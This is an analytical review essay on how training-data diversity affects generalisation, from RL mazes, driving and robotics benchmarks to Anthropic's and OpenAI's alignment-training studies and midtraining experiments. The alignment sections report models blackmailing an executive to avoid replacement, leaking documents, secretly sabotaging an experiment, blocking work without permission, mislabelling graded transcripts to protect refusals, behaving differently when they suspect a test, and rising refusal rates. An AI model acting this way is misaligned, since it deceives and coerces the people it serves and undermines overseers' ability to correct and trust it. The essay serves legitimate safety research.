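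That method calculated the highest possible reward for each maze exactly, whereas a developer usually has to estimate it from the rewards agents have achieved so far. With such estimates, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the chest game, because agents rarely earned a high reward on the separating levels and so the estimates for those levels were too low.

The methods failed when the original data had no separating levels, unless their edits could create some. The reward also has to be correct in the rare levels, which is easy to arrange when the goal is to reach cheese but much harder in a moral dilemma.

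The results are still relevant to the problem Deitz raised with curb ramps, that a developer may not know which unusual cases to add. With the regret method, the developer does not need to know the shortcut in advance, because the method finds useful cases by searching for poor performance.

### Goals that outlast later training

Training often happens in stages, so varied cases may arrive after an agent has already learned a shortcut. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such stages interact. They trained agents in a maze to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and retrained copies of them on a different target. They then had 108 agents choose between pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had not appeared in training.

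The agents chose consistently. Scores for each object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. Features of the first target still attracted the agents after the second stage of training, even when the second target lacked those features. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to favour it more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

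Suppose an agent first learns to reach red crosses and then red rings. Going towards red already works, so the second stage does little to teach the agent about rings. A developer would need to add levels in which going towards red leads to the wrong object. Brown and Young did not test that remedy, but their results support Yang and Park's finding with cities that variety added late may help less than variety present from the start.

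It is hard to predict which feature an agent will rely on. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour, but an agent that Koch and colleagues had trained to reach yellow gems chose a yellow star over a red gem.

### Driving in one, two and three environments

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tested driving models in VISTA, a simulator that builds realistic scenes from recordings of real drives. The paper describes each setting by five factors: rural or urban, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. The label "USuDDC", for example, means urban, summer, dry, day and cars.

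The first model's training data covered rural summer days in dry weather with cars. The second model's data also included the same conditions at night, and the third's also included urban days. The table gives the share of test drives that each model completed.

| Test setting | Rural day | Rural day and night | Rural day and night, urban day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, summer, dry, day, cars (in training for all) | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
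| Urban, summer, dry, day, cars | 60.6% | 70.1% | in training |
| Urban, summer, rain, day, cars | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Urban, summer, rain, day, animals | 84.8% | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| Rural, summer, dry, night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Rural, fall, dry, day, cars | 96.6% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Rural, winter, snow, day, cars | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

The paper presents the rise from 60.6% to 70.1% as a benefit of diverse training, but the added environment was a rural area at night and the test was in a city by day. Adding it slightly lowered success in cities in the rain, and also lowered success on rural nights with animals, although the new training data was closer to that test.

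Chance may explain some of these results, because each test consisted of only 100 short drives. If the drives are independent, the rise to 70.1% is about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence, and the fall in snow from 99.1% to 94.1% is about two standard errors. The clearest results are the gains in urban rain from adding urban days to the training data, at about three standard errors each. Mallak and Maalouf used the same routes for every model, which should make the comparisons somewhat more reliable than these figures indicate.

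The first model also did worse on city streets in dry weather than in rain. Rain is unlikely to make driving easier, so the recordings probably differ in other ways too, such as the shape of the road.

Changing how the models processed images made a larger difference. A model trained from scratch on rural summer days completed 57.2% of drives in unfamiliar settings. A model using image features from BLIP-2, which had already trained on a large collection of general images, completed 88.5%, although its driving data still came from one environment. This resembles Ramanujan and colleagues' wildlife result, in which general photographs helped more than any particular choice of categories. But BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds per decision, and a car at 40 mph travels 42 metres in that time. With CLIP's features, the model completed 86.4% of drives and took about 0.07 seconds per decision.

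Mallak and Maalouf also report that going from 5 to 14 recorded drives raised success in unfamiliar settings by 11.8 percentage points, but the season of the recordings also changed, from spring to summer. With summer data in both cases, success rose by 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. Training on one fall drive gave 51.5% success, compared with 45.4% for five spring drives. The content of the recordings therefore mattered at least as much as their number, though with so few drives the result may depend on the particular roads.

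### More scenes or more camera angles

Robots that learn from demonstrations often fail when someone moves the camera. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, trained a robot's vision network on still images alongside the demonstrations. Each scene appeared several times, with different camera angles, lighting or clutter. They trained the network to produce similar representations for images of the same scene and different ones for images of different scenes, so that it could learn to ignore the camera angle.

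The researchers separately varied the number of simulated environments and the number of variations of each state. The figures are success rates under changed camera angles.

| Environments | Variations per state | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.48 |

Training on a hundred times as many environments raised the success rate by 0.16. The paper describes the growth as log-linear, which means each tenfold increase in environments adds about the same amount, in this case 0.08. Going from 100 to 1,000 environments takes 900 new ones, and the next gain of 0.08 takes another 9,000. If the pattern continued, reaching a success rate of 0.59 would take a million environments.

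For the same number of images, adding variations of the same state raised the success rate more than adding environments. Each doubling of the variations added 0.05, compared with about 0.024 for each doubling of the environments. Starting from 10,000 environments with ten variations each, reaching 0.48 would take either twice as many variations or about four times as many environments. This may be partly because only the camera changes between two views of one scene, whereas other things also change between views of different scenes. The individual gains are uncertain, since even with 60 trials per figure the standard error would be about 0.06, but success also improved with more data when the lighting and clutter changed.

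Adding a varied dataset without this kind of training helped much less. When the researchers only added demonstrations from DROID, a large public robotics dataset, the success rate under changed camera angles stayed at about 0.20 to 0.30. With their method and the same data, it reached 0.60 on one task and 0.70 on another. DROID shows each state from only two angles, so the improvement came from how the training used the data.

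### Complex training data in physics

Engineers use models to predict how a physical system will change, such as how a wave spreads or a fluid swirls. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 versions of these models on eight kinds of simulated physics. They varied how much the system changed between frames and how complex its starting state was. The training data covered three combinations: slow change from simple states, medium change from medium states, and fast change from complex states.

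The researchers compared three training sets of equal size. One contained more of the simple combination, one was balanced and one contained more of the complex combination. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the true values. It also gives the relative loss, which is a model's error in a setting divided by its error on the three training combinations.

| Test settings | Error, more simple | Error, balanced | Error, more complex | Relative loss, more simple | Relative loss, more complex |
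|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training combinations | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New combinations | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 | 2.46 | 2.77 |
| Slower or faster change | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.98 |
| Simpler or more complex states | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| Both | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 | 4.36 | 4.96 |

More complex data lowered the error in every row, by 3% to 7%, and most of the drop came from moving to the balanced set. Moving further towards complex data lowered the error a little where the speed of change was unfamiliar and raised it very slightly in two other rows. These results fit Loukas and colleagues' argument for evenly spread training data better than they fit the idea that harder examples are always more useful.

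The growth in relative loss that Chu and colleagues emphasise does not mean that a model got worse. If a new model lowers error from 0.10 to 0.08 in familiar settings and from 0.20 to 0.19 in unfamiliar ones, the relative loss rises from 2 to about 2.4, but someone who needs accurate predictions would still choose the new model.

The relative losses also overstate the gap for most predictions. With the more complex training set, the paper's average ratio of error under slower or faster change to error on the training combinations is 4.98, but dividing one average error by the other gives only 1.9. The paper calculates the ratio for each model and kind of physics before averaging, so kinds of physics with tiny errors in training can dominate the average. For example, an error that rises from 0.01 to 0.09 counts as a ninefold loss, even if the prediction remains good.

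In the benchmark, changing the proportions of the training data left most of the error under shift in place. All three training sets used the same three combinations, so none included the missing speeds of change. Broader initial training did not reliably help either. Models first trained on other physics data did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch in 37.5% of comparisons, whereas general image features had helped the driving models a great deal.

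### Where accuracy rose and where it fell

The clearest gains came in tests that shared a feature with the added data. Training on urban daytime driving helped in urban rain, and training on game levels with randomly placed coins helped on other levels with randomly placed coins. In physics, training on the more complex set instead of the balanced one lowered the error by 9.5% for fast change from complex states, and by 5.8% when the change was faster than in training.

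The losses were mostly in conditions that the original data had covered well. Training on the same physics set raised the error by 7.6% for slow change from simple states, one of the combinations in training, and by 8.0% for slow change from even simpler states. In driving, success fell by one or two points on the original rural days and by about five in snow. Mallak and Maalouf attribute such losses to models' finite capacity. In physics, the total amount of data was also fixed, so including more complex examples meant including fewer simple ones. Weighting rare inputs involves the same trade-off.

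Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the system will be used. Adding urban days to the training data raised success in urban rain with cars by 14.4 points and lowered it in rural snow by 5.3. If a system drives only in those two settings, the addition raises its average success when more than 27% of drives are in urban rain. If failures in snow cause worse accidents, that share would have to be higher for the addition to be worthwhile.

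Varied data helped more per example in CoinRun than in driving. A small share of varied levels corrected most of the failures, probably because they all contradicted the same shortcut, as in the cow example. Night, snow and city streets change an image in different ways, so a driving model may have to learn something separate about each.

### What the simulations leave out

Each driving test lasted only 200 steps at 30 frames a second, or less than seven seconds. A model that completes 98.3% of such drives would fail about once every six and a half minutes if failures were equally likely throughout a longer trip. The models only had to steer and control their speed. The tests included nothing like stopping for a school bus or interpreting a line of cones, two situations where Waymo's cars failed.

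In the physics experiments, the correct answers came from the same simulator that produced the training data. Real measurements contain noise, gaps and influences that the equations leave out. The robotics study also included tests on real robots, but the tasks were simple, such as putting a pen in a cup, and the researchers did not focus on whether the robots could handle entirely new objects.

In all of these experiments, someone also had to decide what could vary. A simulator can combine rain, darkness and traffic in any way if its designers included them, but it cannot produce a police roadblock unless someone added one. Searching for levels with high regret has the same limit, because it can find the agent's worst failures only among the situations the simulator can create.

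## Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments on alignment training

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post from January 2026, argues for using broader data in alignment training. Little work had directly tested the idea at the time, but within six months Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI had each published relevant experiments.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

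Anthropic's experiments grew out of a failure it reported in 2025. Its paper *Agentic Misalignment* describes tests in which 16 models from several developers played Alex, an AI agent that reads and sends email for a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, Alex has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is changing direction, that an executive called Kyle will have it replaced that afternoon, and that Kyle is having an affair. Alex can send messages without approval, so it can threaten to expose him.

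Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80, GPT-4o in 15 and Qwen3-235B in 9. In another scenario, a competitor asked for confidential defence blueprints, and every model sent them in at least some runs.

The conflict and the threat caused this behaviour. When Anthropic removed both, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked the documents, in a single run. Explicit instructions helped only partly. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

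These rates do not measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, and Anthropic knew of no case of that happening. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also removed honest alternatives, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable.

The staging may also have affected the results in the other direction. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what caused its behaviour, so this does not establish what the model believed. Still, it gives some support to the objection that a model can learn to behave well only in tests.

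### A gap in training coverage

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the Claude models' behaviour. Alignment training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident. The behaviour might have come from training on other skills, such as coding. Or alignment training might not have covered the situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its initial training on a huge collection of text.

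They concluded that the gap in training data was largely responsible. The great majority of Claude 4's alignment examples were chats without tools, so the format of the agentic setting was out of distribution. On this account, the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI and continued it the way many such stories go.

In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved less often when the AI was named Claude than when it had another name, although it still misbehaved often. It seems to have partly associated good behavior with the name, much as an image classifier can associate the label "cow" with grass.

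The researchers also trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though the stories were not about blackmail or anything like it. Further reinforcement learning lowered misbehaviour instead of raising it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that a scaled-down version of the usual alignment training lowered the rate only slightly before progress stopped, as expected if that training did not cover the situation.

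The case for a gap is good but not conclusive. Stories about well-behaved AIs might help whatever caused the blackmail. The reinforcement learning used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it provides evidence against the idea that alignment training rewarded blackmail, but little evidence about whether the behaviour had spread from coding or other skills.

### Training on near-copies of the test

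The obvious way to fill a gap in training data is to add the missing cases. Kutasov and colleagues measured the result by averaging a model's rates of misbehavior on three honeypot evaluations, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The blackmail scenario was published after the model's initial training, so it could not have been in that training data.

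The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests. In one, an AI that inspects fishing vessels is about to compete with a rival system for its job, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. They ran the model on these scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which it did not misbehave. Training on them lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%.

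That is a small improvement, given that the data closely matched the test and always showed the right action. The transcripts may have helped so little because they mostly showed the model what it already did. It resisted most such temptations before the training, and the researchers had selected the examples from its own responses.

The researchers then generated new responses by giving the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and respect human decisions, and deleted these instructions from the transcripts before training. The model took the same action in the transcripts as before, but its responses were more likely to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set of these transcripts lowered misbehaviour to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset contained 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.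 With about 85 million tokens of training data, the rate fell to about 1%.

An agent that does its work without giving reasons could be following any of several rules, including "don't sabotage the rival if it isn't worth the trouble". A response that gives ethical reasons is harder to reconcile with that rule. In these datasets, the reasons appeared in the visible responses because the researchers had turned off the models' separate reasoning mode.

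Kutasov and colleagues report that training on near-copies of the honeypots lowered the honeypot scores without reducing misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment. A developer relying on those scores would therefore overestimate how well the model behaves elsewhere.

Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios of this kind. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

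It is less clear that near-copies teach models to recognise tests. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5. If near-copies were the main cause, Opus 4.5 should have mentioned it less often.

### Training on advice

Kutasov and colleagues also built a dataset in which the user, instead of the AI, faces the dilemma. In one example, a cybersecurity specialist at a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. The model asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, suggests ways to speed up approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. It takes no actions itself, and nobody is threatening to replace it.

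Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the broader assessment. At least in these tests, training on advice can evidently change what a model does as well as what it recommends.

The researchers based the dataset on Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude wrote scenarios based on different parts of the constitution, drafted the user's messages and revised them to sound more natural. It then drafted a response to each and rewrote it to follow the relevant part of the constitution more closely.

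The final rewriting turned out to matter most. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on the three honeypots.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies, model's ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
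| Advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without rewriting the user's messages | not given | 2% |
| Advice without the final rewriting of responses | not given | 19% |

Producing the advice was slow because Claude wrote each response twice with access to the constitution. After training, a model behaved better without going through those steps, as proponents of such training had hoped.

### Documents and stories

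Some of Anthropic's training data was even less like the tests. It included invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and stories that described an AI character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions. Training on a large collection of these documents lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These figures come from models at an earlier stage of training and cover only the blackmail test, so they are not comparable with the 1% for advice.

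Models that behaved better before reinforcement learning kept their lead through it, much as Brown and Young's maze agents kept their attraction to the first target. But this later training also aimed at harmlessness. Training that rewarded cheating would be a harder test, and Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat in that case.

### Adding unused tools

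One of Anthropic's experiments came closer to isolating the effect of varied contexts. The original training environments covered many topics, but most were a harmful request in a chat, with few or no background instructions. The researchers left the user's message unchanged and added descriptions of tools and more varied, complex background instructions. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always in the conversation, so the new environments were still unlike the honeypots.

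Mixing these environments with the original ones made the model improve faster on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in their introduction, whereas in their results they call the improvement small but significant. They give no number for it in the text. They changed the tools and the instructions together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

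This is roughly what the coverage explanation predicts. If the model had come to associate good conduct with plain chats, seeing tools during alignment training should weaken that association, even when the model doesn't use them. The gain was small, which suggests that much of the problem had another cause, or that a model has to practise using tools well, not just see them listed.

### Variety, response quality and distance from the test

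Kutasov and colleagues conclude that diverse alignment data is important for generalization. Their experiments changed three things that are easy to confuse: how varied the situations were, how good the responses were, and how much the training data differed from the test.

The evidence is strongest for response quality. Better responses lowered the figure for the near-copies from 15% to 3%, and rewriting lowered the figure for the advice data from 19% to about 1%. The situations stayed largely the same in each comparison.

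The effect of the training data's distance from the test is harder to judge. Advice did better than near-copies on the broader assessment, but its responses had also gone through the final rewriting. Without that step, the advice data left misbehaviour at 19%, even though extra instructions had already improved the first drafts. Near-copies with responses produced in a similar way brought it down to 3%, but with roughly ten times as much data. Isolating the effect of distance would require training on an equal amount of near-copies with responses rewritten in the same way, and the researchers report no such comparison. One clear advantage of training data far from the test is that the test can still show whether good conduct carries over.

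The main evidence that variety helps is the small gain from tools and instructions. Rewriting the users' messages was partly meant to remove patterns that recurred across the dataset. Skipping this step made no clear difference, but a rate near 1% leaves little room for improvement. The advice data covered many principles and kinds of request, but nobody compared it with equally good advice about a single kind of dilemma.

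Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of documents, advice and varied environments added up. This supports using several methods, but it doesn't show that more variety within any one of them would help.

### Rewarding good conduct in twelve domains

OpenAI's study separated some of these factors more clearly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and careful planning around risks. They also chose twelve domains, such as medicine, law, education and creative writing. A language model wrote difficult conversations that combined a trait with a domain, along with criteria for grading the responses.

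In one conversation, a user wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before important visitors arrive in 50 minutes. Changing the lights requires a software update, and most of the robots are in use. The criteria favour the least risky plan that would work, such as updating only a few robots that are charging where the visitors will pass.

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. They trained the first on OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning data. For the second, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations and rewarded good conduct in them. On conversations of the same kind that were not used in training, the second model averaged 0.607 and the first averaged 0.406.

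Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested both models on 53 evaluations developed independently of the training data, covering deception, cheating on coding tasks, health advice and other conduct. The model trained on good conduct scored higher on 44 of them, and the difference was statistically significant on 30. It scored significantly lower on three. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. It also did at least as well as the other model on tests of science, mathematics, coding and following instructions, so the researchers found no loss of ability from giving up 5% of the usual data.

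This fits the proposal that a small share of difficult cases can improve behavior with little downside. The researchers trained three more versions to find out which feature of the cases mattered.

### Fewer domains and a different reward

One version had no health or science conversations in its added data. It still improved on health and mental health evaluations about as much as the version with all twelve domains. Good conduct had therefore carried over to a subject missing from the added data, although the usual 95% of the data may have included health questions.

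Another version used only health conversations for the added 5% and was then tested on other subjects. A third version used the varied conversations again but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of good conduct.

| Added conversations | Reward | Evaluations | Higher scores | Significantly higher | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve domains | Good conduct | 53 | 44 | 30 | 9.1 points |
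| Health only | Good conduct | 19, none on health | 17 | 14 | 11.3 points |
| Twelve domains | General helpfulness | 10 | not given | 0 | not given |

Rewarding good conduct had produced significant gains on seven of the ten evaluations in the last row, so varied conversations were not enough by themselves. A grader that scores only helpfulness may give full marks to an answer that pleases the user but overstates the evidence. Adding more conversations graded this way would not correct that problem.

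The health-only version shows that the added data did not need to cover many domains to bring broad gains. This result initially surprised Jagadeesh and colleagues and partly inspired the study. It is similar to an earlier finding in the opposite direction, that training a model to give bad health advice can make it misbehave in unrelated areas.

The averages don't show that health data works better than varied data, because the 11.3 points come from 19 evaluations and the 9.1 points from a different, larger set. Two models with identical gains can have different averages if the averages cover different tests. Suppose both models gain 15 points on each of ten tests of cheating and 5 points on each of 43 other tests. The average gain is 6.9 points over all 53 tests, but 10.3 over a set of 19 that includes the ten on cheating.

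One test allows a rougher but fairer comparison. On coding tasks with no honest solution, the health-only version raised the score for avoiding cheating from 0.136 to 0.400. The twelve-domain version raised it from 0.145 to 0.364 on the tasks that neither model refused. Refusals were rare on this test, so the figures are roughly comparable, and they provide no evidence that the other eleven domains helped.

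### What this does to the case for diversity

Both studies make it hard to defend the simple version of the diversity thesis, that more varied situations lead to better conduct elsewhere. OpenAI got no significant benefit from varied situations with an ordinary reward, and Anthropic got little from near-copies or advice without good responses. Photographs of cows are usually easy to label correctly, so most of the work is in collecting unusual ones. Producing the correct response is often the hard part of alignment training, and an unusual dilemma with a mediocre response may teach a model very little.

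The health-only result concerns variety of domains, not every kind of variety, because health conversations can vary a great deal in what the user wants, what is uncertain and what could go wrong. The result is still compatible with a narrower claim that variety helps. Neither company has reported a more conclusive experiment, which would hold the reward and the amount of data fixed, change only the number of domains or kinds of decision, and run the same tests on every model.

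Transfer learning theory suggests why training on one domain might be enough. If good conduct depends on a few shared traits, such as honesty and caution, health conversations may require most of them.

Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for such shared traits by comparing the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. If one trait determined all the scores, models that did well on one evaluation would tend to do well on the others. The average correlation between evaluations was 0.107, which is weak but higher than chance would produce. Scores within some groups of evaluations were much more strongly correlated.

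If a model's behavior does depend on shared traits, the tests were less unfamiliar than they look. Admitting that a medical study cannot be verified and admitting that a coding task is impossible differ in subject, format and grading, but both require honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as part of their hypothesis. Their results are therefore good evidence of transfer between subjects, but weaker evidence about decisions that require something other than the fifteen traits.

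### Refusals, realistic tests and pressure

A model can score well on many safety tests by refusing to answer. Training on good conduct raised the refusal rate from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Refusing is sometimes right, but refusing nearly twice as often in everyday chats is a drawback.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers compared only the responses where neither model had refused. Scores were still higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average. But seven of the twenty measured the traits the model was trained on. Averaging the published figures gives a gain of about 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other thirteen. The two models scored almost the same on the tests of scheming and of deception in the model's written reasoning, so refusals may explain much of the improvement there.

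Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use, which should be harder for a model to recognise as a test. The model trained on good conduct scored higher on 14 of these, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations, as calculated from the published averages. The model may have behaved better when it detected a test, or real conversations may have offered fewer chances to misbehave. Either way, 3.6 points is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

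The training also helped the model keep behaving well when instructed not to. When the researchers told the models to give misleading medical guidance, the ordinary model's average health score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both responded about equally to instructions to give careful guidance, so the training had not just made the model less responsive to instructions in general.

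In another experiment, the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice. On a test of general misalignment, the score fell by 0.08 for the model trained on good conduct and by 0.36 for a comparison model. But the comparison model had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

### New scenarios for newer models

The original blackmail tests can no longer measure much. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completely avoided blackmail in them. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four newer models from three developers also refused to commit blackmail or espionage in two of the published scenarios. The paper attributes these refusals to how long the scenarios have been public, and calls for harder and less public ones. The problem resembles domain contamination in image tests.

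In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) built new scenarios and found new failures. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent and objects to an experiment on another AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never interfered secretly, but in 2 to 13 of 20 runs each, they blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

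The Claude models did worse at a grading task. They read transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on moral grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance, and labeled whether it had complied. When the researchers said that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When they said this about "compliant" labels instead, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. With a stricter definition of compliance, it gave the correct label 92.2% of the time even when told that "non-compliant" labels would be used for this training.

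Anthropic had used its newer training methods on every model since Opus 4.5, so good results on blackmail did not carry over to every conflict of values. More ethical reasoning might not correct this failure, since the models often gave ethical reasons for the false label. It is unknown whether the newer training made such behaviour more or less common, because the study did not compare models trained with and without it. Lynch and colleagues had also searched for failures and tailored some scenarios to particular models, so their rates do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use or rank developers fairly.

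### The developers' own cautions

Kutasov and colleagues write that their tests cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful actions on its own. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models and cannot fully explain why some of the methods work. They also say other companies might get different results, because the methods depend on Anthropic's data, tests and constitution.

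Jagadeesh and colleagues call for tests with stronger attacks, longer harmful training and more kinds of model. They think society should help decide which values an AI should have, and they do not offer their fifteen traits as the answer. The choice of traits matters when interpreting the scores, because the training can only spread conduct that someone chose to reward.

Each company studied its own models using private training data, and many of OpenAI's evaluations are also private. Outsiders can try similar methods on open models but cannot repeat these experiments. It is somewhat reassuring that the two studies agree, because the companies compete and used different methods. Anthropic's main experiments trained models to imitate written responses, while OpenAI rewarded models for their own responses and did not first train them on invented documents.

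## Other experiments on the breadth of safety data

Researchers have also tested safety data on open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Most of these experiments change one thing at a time, which makes it easier to see why an addition works or fails.

### Explaining the values first

When Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about Claude's constitution, they were using midtraining, an extra stage between a model's initial training on general text and its alignment training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried this method on open models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote a model spec, which sets out how a model should behave and why, and generated varied texts discussing it. They trained models on these texts, then on demonstrations of the intended behavior.

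The texts are meant to settle what the demonstrations leave ambiguous. Suppose every demonstration shows a model preferring one cheese to another, such as cream cheese to Brie. The model could be learning to prefer affordable things, to prefer American things, or just to like certain cheeses. A demonstration with an expensive American cheese would separate the first two possibilities, but more demonstrations like the original ones would not.

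Li and colleagues trained one copy of a small Llama model on texts that attributed a set of cheese preferences to affordability, and another copy on texts that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on identical demonstrations of those preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The texts had less effect without the cheese demonstrations.

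The researchers also used versions of Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests. Their demonstrations were short chats without tools. Using both the texts and the demonstrations reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Demonstrations that included written reasoning, but without the texts, reduced it to 48% and 14% respectively, so the texts helped Qwen2.5-32B much more. With the texts, the researchers also needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to match the results of demonstrations alone. However, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the texts when it had enough demonstrations that included reasoning.

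The tests differed from the demonstrations in form but covered the same subject as the spec, which gave guidance on self-preservation and protecting one's goals, and even explained how fear of termination can distort judgement. The results are good evidence that written reasons can carry over from chats to an agent's conduct, but they provide little evidence about moral problems that the spec leaves out.

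Li and colleagues also compared two ways of extending a spec that had only five rules. One version explained the reasons for each rule, and another of the same length split the rules into many narrower ones. Both lowered misbehaviour, but the explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety policies to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

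### A stress test with trading ships

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens to alignment midtraining when later training is less favourable to it. They invented a setting called Dispatch, in which an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs. The clerk can either hire the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which ignores price, excludes unqualified crews and gives priority to qualified crews that have had fewer runs that year.

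Often both rules lead to the same crew. In one example, only a crew called Kest is skilled enough for the run, and its total quote of 405 coins is also the lowest. If Kest raised its price by 200 coins, a clerk following the charter would still choose it, but a clerk who wanted the cheapest crew would choose another.

The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text. Some of the text described clerks who follow the charter, some described clerks who maximise profit, and some was unrelated. After general training in following instructions, each copy trained on 8,192 assignments where following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice of crew. In other versions, they replaced 164 of these assignments (2%) with ones where the two rules conflict. The table shows how often each copy followed the charter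 in new assignments where the rules conflict.

| Subject of the earlier text | No conflicting examples | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The text had a strong effect when the examples were ambiguous, as in the cheese experiment, but 164 contrary examples removed most of it. The model trained on charter texts then followed the charter in only 13% of cases, compared with 5% for the model trained on unrelated text. Using a billion tokens of charter texts raised this only to 17%. The profit model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's choice, by 46% to 38%, although Baines and colleagues describe the effect as a reversal in both directions.

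The 164 short examples can outweigh 190 million tokens because they are the only examples that favour one rule over the other. The other 8,028 fit both rules equally well. A model that follows the charter therefore gets 2% of the training examples wrong, while one that picks the cheapest crew gets them all right.

The same mechanism makes the results encouraging for marginal cases. Charter-following rose from 37% with no relevant text to 77% with 164 examples favouring the charter. In two smaller Gemma models, these examples raised it from 22% to 65% and from 43% to 85%. A similar share of varied levels was effective in CoinRun.

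The charter-trained model with 164 contrary examples described and endorsed the charter about as readily as the one without them, so asking the models about the charter would not have revealed the change in conduct. This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning about using written answers to predict conduct.

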